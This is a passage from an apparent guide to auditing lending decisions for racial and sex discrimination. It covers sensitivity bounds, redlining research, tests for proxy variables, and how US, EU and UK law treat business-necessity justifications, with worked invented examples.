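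In the later work, Jung and colleagues sorted New York's 76 police precincts into three sets by the share of stopped people who were non-White, and found similar disparities in each. These results were less secure than the main result. In the precincts where that share was highest, an average error of 0.7 percentage points in the estimated risks might reverse the gap. That error is large relative to the average risk of 1.7%, but they chose the figure because a simulation with severe hidden factors produced errors of that size.

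The method also needs an outcome that people have recorded fairly. An officer either finds a gun or doesn't, but if an employer measures success by supervisors' ratings, any prejudice in those ratings will bias the estimates of risk. The sensitivity test in the later work would not detect this, because it assumes that the recorded outcomes of the people who were frisked are correct. The problem with Harvard is more basic, because there is no agreed, measurable outcome that its admissions staff were trying to predict.

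Lending has a fairly clear aim, but profit measures it better than repayment does. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compared profits on about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned less than loans to other groups, which suggests that the lender had been relatively generous to them. The lender's model underestimated credit risk for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. A good adjustment can therefore favour either side, and an auditor who adopts one should be ready for it to reverse the original finding.

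### Other ways to allow for qualifications

The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing results instead of decisions. If B's borrowers repay more often than A's, the lender may be holding B to a higher standard. But average repayment rates can mislead. Jung and colleagues imagine that applicants in one group have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and applicants in the other have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone above 90% applies the same standard to both groups, yet the second group's borrowers repay more often. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality.

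*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) shows that combining Becker's test with the plain comparison of approval rates is much more reliable than using either alone. If a group has a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the lender must be holding it to a higher standard, provided that the group's share of applicants steadily rises or falls as the chance of repayment goes up. This condition held approximately in four datasets from lending, education and criminal justice.

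This test would be useful to the lending auditor because it requires no control variables from the lender. The auditor already knows that B has a lower approval rate, and if B's borrowers also repay more often, the finding is hard to explain away. If they repay less often, the test is inconclusive. It can also fail when lenders find it easier to judge risk in one group than in the other. In an example by Gaebler and Goel, a lender applies one 50% threshold to everyone but approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and borrowers in the second group repay more often (67% against 62%). *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts the test to peer review, cautions that later scholarly success is only a stand-in for what the people accepting papers value.

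Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, compare release rates among defendants who would behave the same way if released. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved, so they estimate this from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. The equivalent for a lender would be to compare approval rates among applicants who would repay.

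Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, object that a decision-maker who does everything right can still look discriminatory by this measure. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a 90% chance of repaying and refuses everyone with a 50% chance. Group A has 80 of the stronger applicants and 20 of the weaker, while B has 50 of each. Of the 82 people in A who would repay, the lender approves 72, or 88%. Of the 70 in B, it approves 45, or 64%. The measure shows a gap of 24 points, although the lender treats people with the same prospects alike.

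The objection is convincing if the lender could not have known more about its applicants. If the lender could have found out cheaply which of the weaker applicants would repay, the 24 points reflect a real and avoidable harm to B. Grossman and colleagues prefer either risk-adjusted regression or a comparison with the best available policy. Using data on about 1.5 million police stops in California in 2022, they found alternative search rules that would have recovered more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities.

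### Is the factor strong enough?

A legitimate factor may still be too weak to explain the gap. The auditor can often check this with a bounding analysis, which calculates how strong an unseen factor would have to be to explain the gap. The idea goes back to the 1950s debate over smoking, when the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some inherited trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers. For a hidden trait to produce the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had identified such a trait.

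Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding later derived a tighter limit that uses two ratios:

- ***R*₁** is how many times as common the factor is in group B as in group A.
- ***R*₂** is how many times the factor multiplies the chance of refusal among people in the same group.

The largest ratio of refusal rates that the factor can produce on its own is:

bound = *R*₁ × *R*₂ / (*R*₁ + *R*₂ − 1)

To see why, suppose a share *p* of A's applicants have the factor, so that a share *R*₁*p* of B's do. If the lender refuses people without the factor at rate *q*, its overall refusal rate is *q* × (1 + *p*(*R*₂ − 1)) for A and *q* × (1 + *R*₁*p*(*R*₂ − 1)) for B. The ratio of B's rate to A's grows with *p*, but *p* cannot exceed 1/*R*₁, because at that point everyone in B has the factor. Substituting *p* = 1/*R*₁ gives the bound.

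In the lending case, the lender refused 48% of B and 28% of A, a ratio of 1.71. Suppose the lender attributes the gap to incomplete forms, which, according to its records, were 1.5 times as common in B and doubled the chance of refusal. The bound is 1.5 × 2 / 2.5 = 1.2, so adjusting for incomplete forms leaves a ratio of at least 1.71 / 1.2 = 1.43. At A's refusal rate, the lender would have refused 280 people in B, and incomplete forms could raise that to 336 at most. It actually refused 480. The auditor should therefore reduce the finding, but at least 144 refusals still need explaining.

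Even this is generous to the lender, because incomplete forms could produce a ratio of 1.2 only if everyone in group B and two-thirds of group A had submitted one. If the shares were 30% in B and 20% in A, incomplete forms would account for a ratio of only 1.08.

The bound is most useful for the fraud alerts, which the auditor cannot see. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are equal, each must be about 2.8 to remove the gap. (The general formula is *r* + √(*r* × (*r* − 1)), where *r* is the observed ratio.) Replacing 1.71 with the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, to allow for sampling error, lowers the figure to about 2.4. If instead an alert doubled the chance of refusal, alerts would have to be six times as common in B to remove the gap, and if it tripled the chance, about 2.7 times as common. If alerts were less than 1.71 times as common in B, they could not remove the gap however strongly they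 affected decisions.

An alert that triples the chance of refusal is quite plausible, so the calculation doesn't refute the lender. But it shows that the auditor should ask how many applicants in each group had alerts and how often the lender refused them. The lender could supply those totals without revealing anyone's alert.

Auditors sometimes judge whether a hidden factor could be that strong by comparing it with the strongest recorded factor, such as missed payments. In *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2022) warn that such comparisons can be unreliable when the hidden factor is correlated with the recorded ones, as fraud alerts and missed payments probably are. They develop a method that allows for such correlation.

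The bound requires few assumptions about the factor. It also holds for a factor with many levels, or for several factors taken together, if *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the largest ratios between any two groups or levels that the definitions allow. A lender's weak explanations may be strong when combined, so the auditor should not dismiss them one at a time. Both ratios must be accurate and describe what the factor adds after any adjustments the auditor has already made. The records must also be complete and accurate, because the formula does not correct for missing applications or misrecorded decisions.

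The auditor should also decide in advance whether to count refusals or approvals, because otherwise a lender could quote whichever makes its explanation look more plausible. The ratio of approval rates is only 72/52, or 1.38, and a factor that favoured A would need both ratios to be 2.1 to account for it. Both calculations are correct, but they describe different factors.

An explanation can be strong enough to account for a disparity and still not be acceptable. In the example with the officers' ratings, poor ratings were 3.5 times as common in B and tripled the chance of refusal, which gives a bound of 1.91. That is easily enough to account for the whole gap, but the bound would be the same if the officers had made the ratings up.

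## When is a neutral factor a proxy for race or sex?

The lender's second reply was that a risk score for the area where each applicant lives explains the gap. Suppose 800 of A's applicants and 300 of B's live in areas with a good score, and the lender approves 80% of applicants from those areas and 40% from the rest. The score then accounts for all 20 points, just as the loan products did. But if most people in the poorly scored areas belong to group B, the score may be a proxy, a factor that is neutral on its face but affects decisions because it stands in for a protected trait.

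### Redlining

In the 1930s, a US federal agency called the Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew maps that graded city neighbourhoods by lending risk. It coloured the lowest grade red, and Black neighbourhoods usually got that grade. "Redlining" came to mean refusing loans in an area, or offering worse ones, because of who lives there. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 made this illegal.

The remaining dispute was whether lenders who avoid an area are responding to its risk or to its residents. A mortgage lender has a legitimate reason to consider location, because it can lose money if a borrower defaults after the home has fallen in value. But an area may be risky partly because lenders have avoided it for decades.

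For a long time, there was too little public data to settle the question. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required lenders to report where they made loans, but an area might have few loans because few people there had applied. From 1990, lenders also had to report the applications they refused, along with each applicant's race, sex and income.

### The Boston Fed study

The first of these reports showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants two to three times as often as White applicants. Lenders objected that the data left out credit history, existing debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston decided to collect the missing information. For *Mortgage Lending in Boston*, Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) consulted lenders and underwriters about what mattered, then asked 131 lenders for 38 more pieces of information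 on each application. The request covered all Black and Hispanic applicants in 1990 and a random sample of 3,300 White applicants, and produced 3,062 usable applications.

In this sample, lenders had refused 28.1% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 2.7. The lenders' objection was largely right. Black and Hispanic applicants had weaker credit histories and smaller down payments on average, and adjusting for the new information lowered the ratio to about 1.6. Lenders would have refused 17% of Black and Hispanic applicants with the same characteristics as the White applicants, compared with 11% of the White applicants. The explanation therefore reduced the disparity from about 18 percentage points to 6.

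Lenders approved 97% of Black and Hispanic applicants with unblemished records. But more than 80% of all applicants had some flaw, and lenders had a lot of discretion over which flaws to overlook. They seemed more willing to overlook flaws for White applicants.

Munnell and colleagues also tested whether location explained the gap. Their main model included the ratio of rents to property values in each census tract (a small area used for counting the population), on the theory that investors expect higher rents where property is a riskier investment. Lenders refused more applications where this ratio was high. Another version of the model in effect compared applicants only with others in the same tract, and the racial gap became larger.

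Munnell and colleagues modelled the factors lenders considered, because little was known at the time about which characteristics predicted default. Their estimate could therefore suffer from included-variable bias if lenders gave weight to a factor that was correlated with race but did not predict default.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics attacked the study for years. In 1995 Browne and Tootell, two of its authors, answered the main objections.

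Some critics followed Becker's proposal to compare results instead of decisions, and pointed out that foreclosure rates were similar in White and minority neighbourhoods. Browne and Tootell replied with an invented example of the inframarginality problem, in which a lender accepts White applicants with a default risk of up to 5% but minority applicants only up to 4%. The approved minority borrowers still default slightly more often (2.4% against 2.3%), because fewer of them are in the safest categories. The critics had also used neighbourhood as a proxy for race, and it was a poor one here because more than half of the minority applicants in the study were buying homes in mostly White areas.

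Other critics said the model left out important variables. In the version that Browne and Tootell used for their replies, the odds of refusal were about 1.9 times as high for Black and Hispanic applicants as for comparable White applicants. Adding a variable for whether the lender had been unable to verify some information lowered this to about 1.8, and adding one for whether the applicant's credit history met the lender's guidelines lowered it to 1.6, which was still statistically significant. But lenders answered the question about guidelines after they knew the outcome, and some recorded that refused applicants with almost no credit problems had failed to meet them. The guidelines variable is therefore tainted, much like the loan officers' ratings.

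A third group suggested that applicants distort the estimates by negotiating, for instance by offering a larger down payment when a refusal looks likely. Browne and Tootell doubted that many could afford to, since recent home buyers nationwide had a median of only $1,036 in liquid assets. They also gave the down payment much more or much less weight in the model, and the racial gap barely changed. One critic's corrections to alleged data errors lowered the odds ratio only from 1.9 to 1.7.

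These replies are convincing on most points, but weaker against the suggestion that many small, unrecorded differences between applicants add up to the remaining gap. Browne and Tootell answered that nobody had explained why such differences should go against minority applicants, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out the suggestion.

### The area or the applicant?

Tootell (1996), in *Redlining in Boston*, used the same data to test whether lenders were responding to the area or to the applicant. When he controlled for applicants' finances but not their race, refusal rates were about 6 percentage points higher in tracts where more than 30% of residents were Black or Hispanic. When he added the applicant's race, the difference between areas was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of the applicant's race was significant. Lenders appeared to be avoiding certain neighbourhoods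 because many of the applicants there were Black or Hispanic.

The effects of area and group could be separated only because so many minority applicants wanted to buy in mostly White areas, where lenders also refused them more often than their finances predicted. The lending auditor could run a similar test, since 300 of B's applicants live in well-scored areas and 200 of A's live in poorly scored ones. If the groups were completely segregated, no analysis of the lender's decisions could show whether it was responding to the area or to the group.

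Location did matter for private mortgage insurance, which the borrower pays for and which protects the lender. Lenders were more likely to require it when the property was in a minority area. This pattern was stronger among the better applications, which suggests that lenders weren't using the insurance to give weak applicants a second chance. An auditor who looked only at approvals would have missed this difference.

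### Mortgage decisions in 2018 and 2019

Since 2018, most lenders have also had to report credit scores, debts relative to income and loan size relative to the home's value. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses the confidential version of these data to study nearly 9 million applications, including what an automated underwriting system recommended for each. These systems, run by government-backed mortgage institutions, are not allowed to use race, or neighbourhood as a proxy for it.

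| Applicants compared | Black–White gap in refusals | Hispanic–White gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Those with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Those also alike in credit score, debts, loan size, income, lender and county | 2 points | 1 point |

Some of the last 2 points may reflect risks that the data do not record. Even among applicants who looked the same in the data, the automated systems were 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants for approval. Since the systems were not given race, this gap must have come from something else, such as savings. This gives some support to the old objection about unrecorded differences, but it cannot show how large those differences were in Boston in 1990.

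Bhutta and colleagues also found that the unexplained gap was largest at the strictest lenders and close to zero at the most lenient. They infer that strict lenders apply tougher standards to the unrecorded risks, so the 2-point figure overstates disparate treatment. Strict lenders' loans performed better than the recorded factors predicted, which favours this explanation over the possibility that those lenders were more biased.

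Some researchers find the remaining gap harder to explain. The Minneapolis Fed's *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities* notes that lenders' stated reasons for denials conflict with some common explanations. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* (2022) reports that Stephen Popick, an FDIC economist, found gaps of 2 to 3 points in 2020 data after similar adjustments.

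On this evidence, mortgage lenders now treat similar applicants much more alike than the Boston lenders did. But Bhutta and colleagues studied only disparate treatment. They left open whether lenders are justified in using each of the factors, such as credit scores, that account for about 7 of the 9 points. Answering that question requires knowing what makes a factor a proxy.

### Is correlation enough?

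The broadest definition counts any factor correlated with the trait as a proxy. The neighbourhood score qualifies. Someone who guessed that every applicant from a well-scored area belonged to A and everyone else to B would be right for 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants.

But this definition is far too broad. As with the loan products, a factor can explain a gap only if it is correlated with group membership. If correlation were enough to make a factor a proxy, the auditor would have to reject every successful explanation, including income and repayment history. Correlation is a reason to examine the neighbourhood score more closely, but not to reject it.

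### Where the predictive power comes from

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) propose a narrower definition, under which a neutral practice is proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because it correlates with the protected trait. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a car insurer that charges people according to whether they shop at a men's clothing store. If men make more claims than women, shopping there will predict claims. But if it doesn't help predict which men drive carelessly, it is useful to the insurer only because it identifies men.

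A neutral factor can become a proxy for race or sex without anyone intending it. A program that searches a large body of data for predictors will find substitutes for a trait that its designers removed, as long as the trait helps to predict the outcome.

The definition can be applied to the neighbourhood score with some invented default rates. Suppose for simplicity that every applicant got a loan, and consider three possible worlds:

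| Share who default | A, good areas | A, poor areas | B, good areas | B, poor areas | Everyone, good areas | Everyone, poor areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 4% | 12% | 4% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Pure proxy | 4% | 4% | 10% | 10% | 5.6% | 8.7% |
| Mixture | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 5.1% | 9.1% |

The last two columns show what the lender would see if it ignored group membership, and there the score predicts default in every row. In the "pure proxy" row, however, the score adds no information about an applicant's risk of default once the applicant's group is known. It predicts default only because applicants in B default more often and mostly live in poorly scored areas. A careful borrower in B is therefore judged by the group's average, which the law against disparate treatment would forbid if the lender used group membership openly.

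In the "mixture" row, people in poor areas are 4 points more likely to default overall but only 2 points more likely within each group. About half of the score's predictive power therefore comes from group membership, which is enough to make the score a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition.

One remedy they propose is to require statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the other variables. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor described a way to do this in 2011. The analyst includes group membership when estimating each factor's weight, then gives everyone the same value for group membership when making predictions. In the "mixture" row, living in a poor area would then add 2 points to an applicant's predicted risk instead of 4.

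### Causal definitions

Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), define proxies by their place in a causal graph. They distinguish two kinds of factor that group membership can influence. A resolving variable influences the decision in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley case, for example, choice of department is a resolving variable if we think it fair to admit fewer applicants to crowded departments. A proxy influences the decision in a way we do not accept.

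A decision rule is free of proxy discrimination, in their sense, if changing the proxy from outside would make no difference to the decision:

P(approval | do(score = good)) = P(approval | do(score = poor))

The lender fails this test if the neighbourhood score is a proxy, because changing an applicant's score from good to poor would lower the chance of approval from 80% to 40%. If the score is a resolving variable, the same difference in approval is acceptable.

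The mathematics doesn't determine whether a factor is a proxy or "resolving". Kilbertus and colleagues leave that choice to whoever draws the causal graph, so a principal could clear itself by calling its factor "resolving". A user of FAIRMIND could do much the same by choosing which variables to label as confounders.

Still, the causal definition captures a problem that the predictive one misses. Suppose the "real risk" row is correct, but defaults are high in the poor areas because banks refused to lend there for decades and local businesses closed. The score predicts default equally well in both groups, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call it a proxy. Someone using the causal definition could still object that it passes the effects of past exclusion on to today's applicants. Whether the lender should bear the cost of correcting this is a moral and legal question that can't be settled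 with repayment data.

### "North of 110th Street"

Bank examiners also look at what a lender's words mean. *Fair Lending*, part of a manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) updated in August 2025, gives the example of a lender that says "It's too risky to lend north of 110th Street". If the lender's territory is mostly Black north of that street and mostly White south of it, examiners may treat the statement as a refusal to lend because of race. The FDIC's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, an older guide that five agencies shared, describes a similar case with a Hispanic area and considers whether a reasonable person who knows the community would take the phrase mainly as a description of the kind of people who live there.

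This approach works well for a loan officer's remark and requires no data on defaults, but it is much less useful for a score. A reader can't infer anything about race from a rating of 3 out of 10 alone, even if every area north of 110th Street gets a 3 and every area south of it gets an 8.

In that case, the auditor can look at where the boundaries fall. The interagency guide tells examiners to look for places where the line between favoured and disfavoured areas departs from the political boundaries or transport barriers a lender might be expected to follow. It also tells them to check whether small White enclaves inside minority areas have better access to credit. If a street where most residents belong to A has a good score, and the surrounding streets have poor scores despite the same rates of vacancy and missed payments, the score is probably measuring something other than risk.

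### Testing the neighbourhood score

**Does it predict repayment within each group?** The auditor compares default rates in good and poor areas separately for A and for B. If the score doesn't predict default within either group, it is a pure proxy. If it predicts default only within A, the lender has no good reason to use it against B's applicants.

In practice the lender knows only how its approved borrowers repaid. If it chose applicants from poor areas more carefully, those who got loans will be unusually safe, and the score will look like a weaker predictor of default than it is. The sample may also be too small to show a real difference in default rates. The lender made 240 loans to B's applicants in good areas and 280 to those in poor areas, which gives a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so it could detect a difference of 8 points but not one of 2.

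**How much does it predict once group membership is accounted for?** The auditor predicts default from the score alone, then from the score and group membership together. In the invented worlds, the effect of living in a poor area would stay at 8 points in the "real risk" row, fall from about 3 points to zero in the "pure proxy" row, and fall from 4 to 2 in the "mixture" row. The comparison shows how much of the score's predictive power comes from its correlation with the trait, but not whether the rest is acceptable.

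The auditor also needs to know each applicant's group, but outside mortgage lending, US rules generally prevent lenders from asking applicants about race. Prince and Schwarcz suggest requiring firms to collect and disclose this information. Without it, a lender that removes race from its model cannot easily tell whether another factor is acting as a proxy for it.

**Does a less correlated factor do as well?** The score might predict default only because people in poor areas have more debts. If so, adding it to a model that already contains each applicant's own debts and payment record will not improve the predictions, and the lender could drop it. The automated systems that Bhutta and colleagues describe assess mortgage risk from the applicant's finances and the terms of the loan, without using neighbourhood. A lender that makes unsecured loans has even less reason to use neighbourhood, since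 it holds no property whose value could fall.

This check can show that the score is unnecessary, but the replacement may also produce a gap. A model based on credit history would, because Black mortgage applicants had credit scores that were on average more than 40 points lower than those of White applicants. The choice is harder if the replacement is also slightly less accurate. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a legal article, suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on how much "proxy power" a variable may have. US law has its own test for less discriminatory alternatives, which applies when a lender offers a business justification.

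If the score fails the first check in a large enough sample, the finding stands. If it passes all three, the lender has a serious case that the gap is justified. Otherwise, the auditor can ask the lender to rerun its decisions with the score at its reduced weight. If this raised B's approvals from 520 to 600 and left A's at 720, the auditor could attribute 8 points of the 20-point gap to the score's use as a proxy. The auditor would still have to ask whether the factors behind the other 12 were good enough reasons to refuse people.

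### When the outcome is the proxy

All three checks assume that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, describes a case where it was not. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

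Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. This gap arose because Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in medical costs than equally ill White patients, partly due to poorer access to care. If the algorithm had ranked equally ill patients equally, the share of automatically selected patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

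The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who tested it against costs would have found little wrong. The bias arose because its designers had used cost as a stand-in for need. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

The same thing could happen with the neighbourhood score. Suppose the lender counts a loan as a default when its staff pass the account to debt collectors, which they do after three months in well-scored areas but after one month in poorly scored ones. Even if people in both kinds of area missed payments equally often, the score would predict "default" within each group and after the auditor accounted for group membership. The applicants' own finances could not replace the score, because they would not predict how long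 the staff waited. The auditor should therefore run the checks on missed payments, which do not depend on when staff pass accounts to debt collectors.

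## What does a business justification excuse?

A lender using a factor that passes every proxy check can still deny far more loans to group B than to group A, and it then has to defend using that factor. Lenders and employers often do so by claiming a "legitimate business necessity", a phrase that combines two legal standards. An employer answering a claim of disparate treatment only has to state a "legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason". If the claim is disparate impact, the employer has to prove "business necessity". An auditor who confuses the two may accept a single unsupported sentence as justification for a disparity.

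Suppose the lender's fifth reply is that it refuses every request for less than $5,000 because small loans cost too much to process. In group A, 100 of the 1,000 applicants asked for less than that, as did 350 of the 1,000 in group B. The lender approved 80% of the other applicants in each group, which makes 720 approvals in A and 520 in B, so the minimum accounts for the whole 20-point gap. In 1994, US agencies illustrated disparate impact with a similar policy, a $60,000 minimum for home loans that excluded many minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses in their areas.

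### Stating a reason

The test for disparate treatment comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, a 1973 Supreme Court case under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Percy Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at an aircraft manufacturer in 1964 and later took part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied, and the company turned him down because of the protest.

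The Court set out three steps:

1. The claimant shows that he belongs to a protected group and was qualified for the job, and that the employer turned him down but kept looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer states a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason.
3. The claimant may show that the stated reason is a pretext, meaning that it hides the real one.

The second step is easy for the employer. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Court explained that an employer must produce some evidence of its reason but does not have to persuade the court that the reason actually motivated it. The burden of persuasion stays with the claimant throughout. The employer's reason can even be foolish, as long as it isn't discriminatory.

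Green could have shown pretext with evidence that the company had kept or rehired White employees who did something comparably serious. The Court added that statistics on the company's general treatment of Black workers might help. Claimants also point to explanations that changed over time, or to rules that nobody had mentioned before the dispute. Green lost when his case went back to the lower courts.

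An employee who disproves the employer's stated reason does not automatically win a discrimination case. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge did not believe the reasons a halfway house gave for demoting and then dismissing a Black supervisor, but wasn't convinced that race was the real motive. The Supreme Court held that a judge may still rule for the employer in that situation. Similarly, if a lender's explanation for a disparity turns out to be false, the auditor's finding stands and the false explanation is worth reporting, but the auditor has not yet shown that anyone discriminated.

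The lender can complete the second step with one sentence about processing costs, backed by a manager's testimony. To look for pretext, the auditor would check whether the lender ever made loans under $5,000 to people in A, whether it introduced the minimum just after applications from B increased, and whether it used to give a different reason. If the auditor finds none of these, the lender has a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment, even if small loans are profitable.

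### Proving a need

The second test began with *Griggs*, the case about Duke Power's diploma requirement. In 1960, 34% of White men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired without a diploma before the requirement were still doing their jobs satisfactorily. The lower courts had found no proof that the company meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intentions were no defence. The employer had to show that the requirement had "a manifest relationship to the employment in question".

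In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court added that after an employer had shown that a test was related to the job, the claimant could still point to another selection method that would serve the employer's legitimate interest with less effect on a protected group. The Court described this as evidence of pretext, which may be one reason people confuse the two legal tests.

*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made the second test much easier for employers. At salmon canneries in Alaska, most unskilled workers on the production line were Filipino or Alaska Native, while most workers in better-paid jobs were White. The Court ruled five to four that the claimants had to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. The employer then only had to produce evidence that the practice significantly served its legitimate goals, and the claimants had to prove that it did not.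 Any alternative they proposed had to be equally effective, taking cost into account.

Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Once a claimant proves that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Congress did not define business necessity precisely but referred back to the Court's decisions before *Wards Cove*, which had described the standard in several ways.

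Under the 1991 Act, business necessity is also no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. An employer who turns away Black applicants because its customers prefer White staff cannot escape liability by proving that the policy is profitable.

The 1991 Act covers only employment. For housing, the main case is *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas charity argued that Texas had awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly White suburbs. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. But it required "robust causality" between a policy and the disparity, so that nobody would be liable for a statistical imbalance alone. It also held that defendants may keep a policy if they prove it is necessary to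 achieve a valid interest. When the case returned to the trial court, the charity lost because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

The table shows who has to prove each point.

| Rule | That a practice causes the disparity | That the practice is justified | That a less discriminatory alternative exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Griggs* and *Albemarle* (employment, 1971 and 1975) | Claimant | Employer | Claimant |
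| *Wards Cove* (employment, 1989) | Claimant | Employer offers evidence, and the claimant must disprove the justification | Claimant |
| Civil Rights Act of 1991 (employment) | Claimant | Employer | Claimant |
| *Inclusive Communities* (housing, 2015) | Claimant | Defendant | Claimant |

### The minimum loan size

Suppose the lender's accounts show that each loan costs $300 to set up and manage, whatever its size. Over the life of a loan, the lender earns 10% of the amount lent, after losses from default and interest on its own borrowing. It therefore breaks even on a loan of $3,000 and loses money on anything smaller.

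These accounts justify some minimum. Under the *Wards Cove* rule, they might also protect the $5,000 figure, because the claimants would have to prove that it served no significant purpose. If the lender had to prove that it needed a $5,000 minimum, it would probably fail, since its own figures show a profit on loans between $3,000 and $5,000.

A $3,000 minimum is also an obvious alternative. Suppose 50 of A's applicants and 100 of B's asked for less than $3,000. If the lender approved 80% of the others, as it does now, it would make 760 loans in A and 720 in B, and the gap would fall from 20 points to 4. If the 240 extra loans averaged $4,000, each would bring in $400 and cost $300, for a total profit of $24,000.

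The lender might reply that its staff are fully occupied, so every small loan would displace a larger, more profitable one. If so, a $3,000 minimum would not serve its interests as well. The auditor could check this by looking at how long applications wait and whether the lender has turned away large loans for lack of staff. Another alternative is to keep the small loans and charge a flat fee to cover processing costs, although this would make them more expensive for the people in B who want them.

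### Proportionality in the EU and the UK

In European law, the nearest equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are "appropriate and necessary". In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires the practice to be "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Under both, once the claimant has shown the disadvantage, the employer or business must prove the justification. That proof must address alternatives, whereas in most American cases the claimant has to prove that a better alternative exists.

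European courts can also weigh the harm to the group against the value of the aim. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company that mounted meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district but at 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said that residents had tampered with their meters. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and keeping people safe were legitimate aims. But even if no other measure would achieve them, the Bulgarian court still had to decide whether those aims outweighed the harm to residents, who could not read their own meters and were stigmatised by the practice.

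The standard American test has no such final step. Once the lender proves it can't afford to go below $3,000 and nobody can show a better alternative, the remaining 4-point gap is lawful, however much it hurts the people refused. A European court could ask whether the lender's savings were worth that harm. British courts are reluctant to treat saving money as a legitimate aim by itself, although in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) the Court of Appeal accepted that an organisation's need to live within its means could be one.

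In the British case *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Home Office staff had to pass a test to become eligible for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the gap before the employer had to justify the test. Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, added that there was no shame in having to justify a practice, because there might be very good reasons for it. An auditor can likewise tell a lender that a finding calls for a justification and that there may be a good one.

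### Separate statements for the gap and its justification

A justification doesn't give anyone in B a loan. If the lender proved tomorrow that it needed its $5,000 minimum, its approval rates would still be 72% and 52%. Only the legal standing of the gap would have changed. The auditor should therefore report the disparity and its justification separately, for example:

- **Disparity:** The lender approved 72% of applicants in A and 52% of applicants in B. Its $5,000 minimum accounts for all 20 points.
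- **Justification:** The lender's accounts support a minimum of $3,000, which would leave a gap of 4 points. The lender has given no evidence that it needs the higher minimum, which accounts for the other 16 points.

Under the four outcomes, 4 points of the finding are justified and 16 are standing. The auditor could instead have written, "After accounting for loan size, we found no disparity." That would be true among applicants who asked for the same amount, but most readers would take it to mean that the lender's policies did not disadvantage B's applicants.

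Separate statements also make errors easier to correct. A model can work out approval rates from the lender's records, but whether $5,000 is "necessary" depends on accounts it may not have seen and on law that varies by jurisdiction. If a lawyer disagrees with the statement about necessity, the statement about approval rates doesn't have to change. The statement about necessity should also name the jurisdiction and the date, since a model trained before April 2026 is likely to describe American credit law incorrectly.

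### American law in late 2026

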